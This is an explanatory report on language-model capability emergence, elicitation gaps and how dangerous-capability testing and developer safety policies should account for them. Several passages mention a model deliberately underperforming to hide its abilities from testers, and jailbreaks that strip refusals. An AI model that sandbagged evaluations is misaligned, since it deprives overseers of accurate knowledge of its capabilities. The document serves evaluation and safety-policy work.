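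Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one model size and 80% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and might conclude that the ability needs the larger size. Zhao and colleagues still found a split between good and bad runs when they used a continuous score, so the metric wasn't causing it.

They also found that task data can substitute for model size. They reset the final layers of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, then trained it on news articles mixed with MMLU training questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU data, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers. Much of what emerged in this experiment was therefore the ability to answer in the right format. At 10%, one group of models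 still failed and another scored at chance or better. Above 20%, all 80 reached at least chance. A model three times as large did so reliably at 10%.

Other abrupt changes seem to reflect a sudden change inside the model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small models through training on tasks such as continuing a repeated string. The probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then rose sharply, at a different moment in each run but earlier on average in larger models. The jump came when the network learned which earlier parts of the text to draw on. Copying these attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump was enough to produce most of the ability.

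That is good evidence that some abilities really appear suddenly. But each test required the model to produce a single fragment of text, and the largest model had only 410 million parameters. Scores on a broad benchmark could still rise smoothly if it combined many small skills that appeared at different times.

### Using fine-tuning to predict a jump

If task data can replace scale, fine-tuning a weak model might show what a stronger one will do without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, its average error at predicting ordinary text. A lower loss means a stronger model.

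1. Save copies of a model at intervals during its general training. The early copies serve as weaker models.
2. Fine-tune each copy on the task, using different amounts of data.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which scores start to rise above chance. This is the point of emergence.
4. Work out how that point moves as the data shrinks, and extend the trend down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

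They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the point of emergence, B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast scores rise after the bend. With D fine-tuning examples, the bend comes at

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants to be estimated. More data raises E, so weaker models with higher losses can do the task.

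In this invented example, a developer's best model has a loss of 1.90 and scores no better than chance on a four-option test, even with ten demonstrations. Let A be 100 points per unit of loss, B 25%, k 0.02, α 2 and C 1.78. All logarithms are base 10.

| Examples | Point of emergence | Score of the model with loss 1.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.28 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1.96 | 31% |
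| 100 | 1.86 | 25% (guessing) |
| 10, in the prompt | 1.80 | 25% (guessing) |

The developer doesn't know the constants k, α and C, but can find the first three points of emergence by fine-tuning the saved copies. Those three points are enough to calculate the constants. The developer can then set D to 10 and forecast that models given ten demonstrations will start to beat guessing at a loss of 1.80. A future model with a loss of 1.75 should score 30%.

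The last step treats ten demonstrations in a prompt as ten fine-tuning examples. This is hard to justify in theory, but it has little effect on the forecast because the logarithm changes slowly. In the example, replacing ten with one would move the forecast only from 1.80 to 1.78, and Snell and colleagues found their real forecasts similarly insensitive.

The forecast that the ability will arrive with the next model also holds only for prompting. The model with a loss of 1.90 already scores 63% after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, so anyone with that data can have the ability now.

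### How far ahead the forecasts reached

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They made forecasts from the smallest model, which scored at or near chance on every task, and checked them against the other two. Using all their data, they predicted the point of emergence to within 0.1 units of loss on all four tasks. They then left out the copies of the small model saved later in training to see how early the forecast would have worked.

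| Benchmark | Task | Training computing at emergence, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions about everyday life | 1.9 times |

A factor of four gives some warning, but not much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in pretraining has halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, better methods alone would make up a factor of four in about 17 months, and a developer who also bought more chips would get there sooner. For abilities that had already started to improve, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance using models trained with a thousandth of the computing.

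The method's accuracy can also depend heavily on which fine-tuning data is sampled. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples at each data size. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast from one set of samples missed by 0.04 units of loss, while the forecast from the other missed by 1.56, an error large enough to make it useless. Someone forecasting a new task wouldn't know whether their samples would give an accurate forecast.

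They also tried the method on a harder case, a programming benchmark called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of its problems, and even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. The method predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. There is no LLaMA 2 model of that size to check the prediction against.

It isn't clear why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence, and Snell and colleagues leave the question open. On MMLU, the point barely moved when they gave models five demonstrations instead of none, or when they trained a short string of numbers to place before the prompt, although the trained string did raise the scores of models already past the point. Fine-tuning moved it substantially, even when they restricted the change to the parameters to a very simple form. Such a restricted update has less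 room to store new facts, so on MMLU the training was probably helping models use knowledge they already had.

### When a newer model's lead is extra preparation

Developers who add task data during general training should get the same effect as fine-tuning, even if they don't call it that. Their models will pass the point of emergence with less compute, and will look more efficient than older models trained without task data.

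Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report putting instructions and benchmark-like material into pretraining. They then fitted this equation:

accuracy = slope × max(0, log computing − point of emergence) + θ × new + chance

Here "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, and "chance" is the score from guessing. The parameter θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computing. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

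Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both tests. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points.

The older models might have caught up for some unrelated reason, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to recreate the gap using only older models. They made fine-tuned copies of the ones that had been trained with at least as much computing as the smallest newer model, then compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. After both groups received the full fine-tuning, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

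Another experiment changed the question format instead of the models. HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles, are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Scored this way, newer models had no clear lead. When the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated their lead there. Newer models therefore seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without having much more knowledge of the subjects. Memorization is also a less likely explanation, because memorized answers should have helped in both formats.

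### Did emergence disappear or move?

Fine-tuning also changed the shape of the curve. This table shows how the older models' MMLU results changed as they trained on more multiple-choice questions. The last column gives the share of the variation in scores that a straight line explains when scores are plotted against the logarithm of compute.

| Fine-tuning examples | Point of emergence, in training operations | Variation explained by a straight line |
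|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 × 10²¹ | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 0.56 × 10²¹ | 95% |

After training on 64,000 examples, models could beat guessing with about a twenty-third of the computing. On GSM8K, they needed about a seventeenth after 320,000 examples. Emergence may have moved below the size of most of the models tested, since the fitted curve still has a bend, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that it gradually disappears. The difference hardly matters for forecasting, because small models that once did no better than guessing now lie on a line that a forecaster can extend.

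MMLU scores still jumped when measured with the Brier score, a continuous metric that Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended. The cause of a jump therefore seems to differ between tasks. In long arithmetic it is mostly the scoring, and in MMLU it is largely the answer format. On GSM8K, 600,000 practice problems could easily have taught the models some mathematics as well.

Some adaptations make capabilities appear more suddenly, because they help only large models. Wei and colleagues report that prompting a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. In one early experiment, fine-tuning on instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Those thresholds have since fallen. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model, and OpenAI trained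 a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people preferred to much larger ones.

### The apparent pace of progress

The rise in benchmark scores over time includes any gains from newer models' practice at the test task. To see how much this practice mattered, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much newer models had raised the best accuracy available at each level of computing. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the improvement was only about a sixth as large on MMLU and a fifth as large on GSM8K.

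If the computing needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, as the efficiency estimate suggests, a 23-fold reduction takes a little over three years. Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples moved MMLU's point of emergence by the same factor within a single set of old models. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but it suggests that a modest change in preparation could look like years of research progress.

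The same problem could affect broader estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score, subtracts the part explained by training compute, and attributes the rest to better algorithms, which it estimates add about 0.3 units of capability a year. Since the score comes from benchmarks, extra practice at benchmark tasks would count as better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) similarly notes that the measured rate of efficiency gains depends on which older method is used as the reference. A fine-tuned older model is a much tougher reference than the same model as released.

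These results are compatible with real progress. Fine-tuning erased the newer models' lead over older models trained with the same amount of computing, but models trained with more computing still did better. The newer models were also cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, after a similar amount of training. An employer who wants to use a model as released benefits from the extra 19 points on school mathematics, whatever their source.

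The result was also less clear when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks without collecting new fine-tuning data for them.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU Pro (exam questions with ten options) | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
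| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

The gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH remained statistically significant, perhaps partly because the practice questions were a poor match. Most had four options, and when the researchers cut MMLU Pro's questions to four options, the remaining gap shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Newer models may also really have been somewhat better at harder problems. Even on GSM8K, a second version of the analysis had a standard error of about three points, so it can't rule out a real lead of several points.

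### Reasoning models and agents

The main studies used models released by mid-2024, before reasoning models were common. The best later check is by Wang and Heckel, who gave ordinary and reasoning-trained models the same short preparation. Besides the Qwen models, they tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a version of it trained for reasoning, and the preparation closed most of the gap between the two. According to published scores, the ordinary model solved 0.6% of the problems in MATH500 and the reasoning version solved 50%, which makes the ability look as if it appeared suddenly. After the preparation, they solved 40.5% and 46.3%.

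This extends the earlier findings to reasoning training, at least for small models and mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead, so equal preparation doesn't remove every difference. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still describes it as contested whether capabilities emerge suddenly.

These studies are much weaker evidence about agents, because none of them fine-tuned agents for long jobs. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well when a system has to combine many skills, since a limited amount of data spread over many tasks often fails to improve a model's general ability. If so, a weak agent could fail after fine-tuning even though the next model would succeed, and their method would not predict that success. Equal fine-tuning might also raise the time horizons of METR's older models and make the trend look slower, but we can't estimate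 by how much from these studies.

Agents could still improve suddenly, because mistakes add up over a long job as they do over the digits of a sum. With 50 steps and no way to recover from a mistake, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of its jobs. At 99%, it finishes 61%. A harness that catches four out of five mistakes would produce that change immediately with the same model, much as a new harness lifted GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. If the improvement came from better models instead, mistakes per step would fall gradually, but the share of jobs finished would rise very little until late.

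## How much more can a model do than its first test shows?

To measure an elicitation gap, a tester keeps the model and tasks fixed, improves the prompt or harness, adds computing power or fine-tunes the model, and then tests again to see how much the score rises. The gap can be large. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples from hacking tests. Meta reported a 5% success rate at exploiting one kind of memory error, and Google's Project Zero team raised it to 100% with straightforward changes to the harness. On another benchmark, five weeks of work raised the reported success rate from 40% to 92%.

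Nobody knows how well a model would score with the best possible elicitation, so testers can measure how far they have raised its first score but not how much further it could rise. Gains on different tests are also hard to compare, because ten points on an easy quiz may represent much less ability than ten points on hard mathematics.

### Gains measured in training computing

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put different gains on one scale by asking how much extra training would have had the same effect. They calculate the compute-equivalent gain of a prompt, tool, harness or fine-tuning method as follows:

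1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computing that a model would need to reach the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Their clearest case is demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a few demonstrations beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with none. OpenAI trained both models on the same amount of text, so their training computing was proportional to their size. The smaller model would therefore have needed more than 175/6.7, or about 26, times as much training computing to do as well without demonstrations. On two other tests, the same calculation gives a factor of only about 2.

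| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26 | 5 to 50 times the running cost |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times the running cost |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | 1 (no gain) to more than 20 | 0.1% of the training cost |
| Writing 100 solutions and submitting the one a trained checker rates highest | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times the running cost |
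| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | None on many language tests, more than 3,900 at following instructions | 0.3% of the training cost |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5. These are rough historical figures, since they took the scores from other researchers' papers and often had only two or three model sizes to compare. The measure also produces huge numbers wherever extra training barely helps. If a model 100 times as large scores only two points more, any enhancement that adds two points has a gain of 100. The measure is meaningless for tasks that a bare model can't attempt at any size, such as operating laboratory equipment.

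### What extra engineering has added

In March 2024, METR compared how much OpenAI's adaptation of GPT-4 improved its performance with how much METR's own adaptation did. It used 195 tasks that it hadn't used to design its harnesses. With METR's simplest harness, the original GPT-4, before any training to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the original model, so the study may overstate the effect of OpenAI's adaptation.

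A year later, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) found a much larger gap in narrower work. It tested whether models could speed up kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the calculations in AI systems. In the original test, which cost less than $1 per problem, the models made the programs an average of 1.05 times as fast. METR then spent about four engineer-weeks building a harness that tried each problem up to 300 times, starting new attempts from the fastest programs so far. With the same three models, the harness raised the average to 1.81 times. METR also removed flawed problems and changed how it timed the programs, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

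Fine-tuning produced a further gain. METR trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best programs the models had written, then tested it on 14 new problems. The training closed almost all the gap between GPT-4o and the newer o3-mini, though 14 problems are too few to measure the effect precisely.

For general software work, more elaborate harnesses have made less difference. In February 2026, METR compared its own fairly simple harnesses with two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It estimated each model's time horizon with both types of harness and repeated the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%, which favors METR's harness but isn't statistically significant.

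*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing models in them. But METR had tried both products, with several models. The programmers could still be right about their own work, because the products are mostly for jobs in which a person often checks in, whereas METR's agents work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

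### Open contests against human teams

Petrov and Volkov, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, invited outsiders to elicit the models' capabilities. In March 2025, they ran AI tracks at two hacking contests in which human teams attempted the same challenges. The first offered AI teams $7,500 in prizes.

| AI entry | Preparation | First contest (20 challenges) | Second contest (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
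| CAI | Custom harness, about 500 hours of development | 19 solved, 20th place | 20 solved, 859th place |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Standard product with a prompt for hacking contests | 19 solved, 21st place | 5 solved, 2,496th place |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours adapting existing harnesses | 19 solved, 33rd place | – |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Harness from earlier research | 14 solved, 66th place | 2 solved, 3,199th place |

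Palisade had chosen the first contest's challenges so that React&Plan would solve about half of them. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19 challenges. The best AI entry finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one.

In the first contest, an entry that took 500 hours to develop finished one place above a standard product with a suitable prompt. The challenges were too easy to separate the best entries, and could be solved without contacting other computers. In the second contest, about two-thirds of the challenges required contacting other computers, which Palisade's harness wasn't designed to do. CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's harness and finished in the top 21% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one. An evaluator who saw only Palisade's entries would have badly underestimated what AI could do in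 that contest.

Entries in the contests could use different models, so these differences aren't purely elicitation gaps. The contests do provide a human baseline of people who were trying to win, and some members of the fastest human teams had years of experience in such contests.

### Letting each attempt run longer

The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model keep working. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens per attempt than testers usually allow. The harness summarized long histories, and the models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right.

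| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
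| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Gains in software were small partly because the usual limits were already high. METR likewise found that raising Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. But HealthBench scores levelled off even though the usual limit was very low. Extra computation seems to help most when a model can check its work, for example by running a program.

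The scoring generously counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later submitted a different one. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more than one answer added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't. When models got no feedback, scoring only their first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Those lower scores are the better comparison with a person who hands in one answer.

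Longer attempts have improved results most clearly on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that each doubling of the token limit raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about 8% more of the tasks in the set. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which most employers and attackers could afford.

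Low token limits can also make progress look slower. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased leading models' estimated 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14, and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. That would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain, however, because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the set, which AISI says takes people 12 hours.

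People often get a much larger budget than the models they are compared with. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, METR researcher joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, but the model runs cost at most a few dollars. The post suggests letting a model continue until its score levels off or the run has cost more than a person would.

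### Have the gains shrunk for recent models?

Some kinds of adaptation now improve results less than they used to. Developers train models to reason step by step and use tools, so testers gain less by adding these themselves. Davidson and colleagues had already found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in the newer models of 2023, and METR's results with Claude Code and Codex fit this pattern. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models benefited less from dividing a fixed budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten separate ones.

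The gains from long attempts have grown. AISI and the security company Irregular found that many models released before November 2025 soon stopped improving as their budget increased, while newer ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes can gain more from extra time. The harness can still matter a great deal. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

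Recent models therefore seem to need less help to get started, but a short test can understate their abilities by more. A test can also be too easy to show a gap. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest narrow hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could barely have raised their scores on that set. None of these studies calculates compute-equivalent gains for recent models, so it is hard to say how the total gain compares with 2023.

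### Lower bounds and lucky winners

A model's score is a lower bound on what it can do, apart from chance and flaws in the test, because reliable success with one harness shows that the model has the ability, even if another harness would work better. METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, but could not confidently set an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. This uncertainty is one reason for safety margins. A model may also underperform deliberately, and then even careful efforts to improve its performance can leave the score too low.

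Searching for the best harness creates the opposite error if the tester reports the winning score from the search. Suppose a tester tries 20 harnesses on the same 100 questions. In one case, every harness would give the model a 50% chance on each question. In the other, 19 would give it a 50% chance and one would give it 60%. A trained person scores 58%. On average, the results would be about as follows:

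| | All 20 harnesses equally good | One harness better |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the search | 59% | 62% |
| Winning harness's score on fresh questions | 50% | 56% |
| True score with the best harness | 50% | 60% |

In the first case, the search would seem to show that the model beats the person. Testing on fresh questions would correct this mistake, because the winning harness was only lucky. In the second case, the model can beat the person, but the search finds the better harness only about 56% of the time. The average score on fresh questions therefore understates what the model can do, though it is a fair estimate for the harness the tester chose. With 400 questions in the search, the tester would find the better harness more than 90% of the time.

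The same thing happened in a real experiment that METR published in July 2026. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps its fastest result will appear to improve even if its changes do nothing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR timed their final programs again, neither was faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though smaller than their best times suggested.

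METR estimates that human experts need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement in the speedrun. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement, and estimates this at between zero and $3,000 for the models it tested. An agent that achieved a 2% improvement by luck would have been credited with $5,000 worth of human work.

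In its time-horizon tests, METR chooses each model's harness on a separate set of tasks to avoid fitting it to the test tasks. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, a much lower score on the final tasks is a sign that the harness fits the earlier tasks too closely. Testers may also repair some failures during the final test, such as crashes and refusals, but not mistakes in reasoning. These repairs can raise a model's score, so in a comparison with people, the human test-takers should also get another try when their equipment breaks.

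## How much adaptation should tests for dangerous capabilities allow?

Heavy help during a test weakens a developer's claim that a model has matched human experts, but it strengthens a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous, because the model fell short even with that help. Tests for dangerous capabilities therefore reverse the usual burden of proof. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI argues that testers need to uncover the full range of what people can do with a model. A determined user may have months or years to work with the model, so a low score from a quick test is weak evidence of safety.

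The two possible errors also have very different costs. A developer who overestimates a model may delay its release or add safeguards that nobody needed. One who underestimates it may give the public a dangerous tool without safeguards. If p is the probability that a determined user could bring the model up to a dangerous-capability threshold, safeguards are worth adding when

p × cost of a missed danger > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

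Suppose a missed danger would cost $990 million and a false alarm $10 million. Safeguards are worth adding once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%, so showing that the model is probably safe isn't enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the break-even probability for such harms could be far lower.

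### Matching the attacker's resources

With unlimited money, someone could train a dangerous model from scratch, so a test that allowed unlimited adaptation would fail every model. A more sensible limit is what the people who might misuse the model could do with it. If S*(m, t, B) is again model m's best score on task t within budget B, the developer has to show that

S*(m, t, B) < dangerous-capability threshold, for every relevant attacker's B

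Here the budget B includes money, skill, data and access to the model. The best score never falls as the budget grows, so it is enough to consider the best-equipped attacker at each level of access.

The relevant attackers depend on the threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers models that help people with a basic technical background create known threats, while "Critical" includes models that help an expert develop a new one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for people with, say, an undergraduate science degree and another for well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. A test for the higher threshold should allow much more engineering.

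An attacker's own skills can be a poor guide to how much adaptation a test should allow, because adaptations are easy to copy. Someone who couldn't fine-tune a model may be able to download a version that an expert has already fine-tuned. For adaptations that people are likely to share, the tester has to match the most skilled person who would publish one.

The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts. A hacker often knows at once whether an attack has worked, so one success in ten tries is useful, but someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong. Anthropic, in the first version of its policy from 2023, counted a model as passing an autonomy task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because developers could probably raise a 10% success rate easily. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours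 of an expert's time.

### Interfaces and published parameters

What attackers can do also depends on how they reach the model.

| Access | What a determined user can do | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Write prompts, build a harness, pay for long runs and look for ways around refusals | The best available harness, plenty of computing and a version of the model that rarely refuses |
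| Fine-tuning service | All of the above, plus training on their own data within the service's rules | Fine-tuning through the service |
| Published parameters | Train the model in any way they can afford, remove its refusals and keep it indefinitely | Fine-tuning aimed at the dangerous task, and an allowance for later techniques |
| Stolen parameters | The same as with published parameters, for the thief and anyone the thief supplies | The same, within the means of those who could steal or obtain them |

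A developer that keeps its model behind an interface can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argues that biological and cyber misuse of such models is therefore relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse happens. That is plausible for common scams and break-ins. It is less reassuring for the harms OpenAI tracks in its framework, which by definition are either immediate or impossible to remedy, so withdrawing the model afterwards would be too late.

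An interface also protects a model only while its parameters stay secret. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic told its testers to assume that theft and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) were possible. They therefore had to test models without the safety training that could hide a dangerous ability.

A developer can retest a model after publishing its parameters but can't take it back, so the test has to allow for any techniques people invent while the model remains useful to them. Keeping one model's parameters private may also delay the spread of a capability only briefly. In 2025, AISI found that models with public parameters were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and it has since measured smaller gaps. It cautions that public models may take longer to match the most recent jumps.

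### What developers and the EU require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on severe risks. The current version of Google DeepMind's policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the European Commission says developers can rely on it to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the Code's requirements for elicitation.

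| Text | Whose resources the test should match | Fine-tuning | Allowance for later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The high end of what people misusing the model are likely to manage | An example of what to do if the parameters will be public | Treats each result as a lower bound, with no fixed margin |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No rule on elicitation | No rule for tests | A new risk report every three to six months |
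| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Systems that people are likely to build in each threat scenario | Not named, but covers "other augmentations" | Alert thresholds meant to give early warning |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Potential misusers, and the model's expected use | Listed among the possible methods | Safety margins, with no fixed size in METR (2025)'s sample framework based on the Code |

OpenAI's rule, the closest to the one derived above, is that tests should use the most capable settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) adds that elicitation must be state of the art and must minimize deception by the model, which could otherwise underperform to hide its abilities. Developers also agree to consider the software that others might foreseeably build around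 a model and the computing power available to run it.

Fine-tuning is more contentious. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company's updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). The complaint has some merit for models that users can access only through an interface, because their parameters could still leak. But the framework does require OpenAI to reassess a model if enabling fine-tuning or publishing the parameters makes an earlier assessment out of date.

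Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Under the May 2025 version, the company had to show that researchers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from a model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. The tests had to include at least basic fine-tuning. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which seems right because wrongly judging a model safe can do more harm than wrongly judging it dangerous.

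The 2026 policy has no such rule. Anthropic now publishes reports that describe its evaluations and explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also recommends that all leading developers make a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. For novel weapons, this argument should cover stolen and modified models. The argument would be hard to make well without thorough elicitation, but Anthropic decides for itself how thorough to be.

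OpenAI's text may also be out of date. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The 2025 version had already replaced that original, so it isn't clear whether the elicitation rule has changed.

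Vague wording also weakens written rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments on elicitation in the policies of seven of 12 companies, including Anthropic's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18% and a high of 34%. They criticize phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Google DeepMind's commitment to "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding" has the same weakness. But the scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may test more carefully than its policy requires.

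### How large should the safety margin be?

A developer can allow for capabilities that its tests failed to elicit by adding a safety margin to the measured score. The margin should cover the extra effort attackers might make, techniques that people may discover before the next test, and measurement error. In this invented example, the threshold is 55 and new techniques add half a point a month to the score.

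| | Behind an interface, retested in six months | Parameters published, in use for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the tester's best effort | 42 | 42 |
| Attackers' extra effort | +3 | +8, including fine-tuning |
| New techniques | +3 | +12 |
| Measurement error | +3 | +3 |
| Score to compare with the threshold | 51 | 65 |

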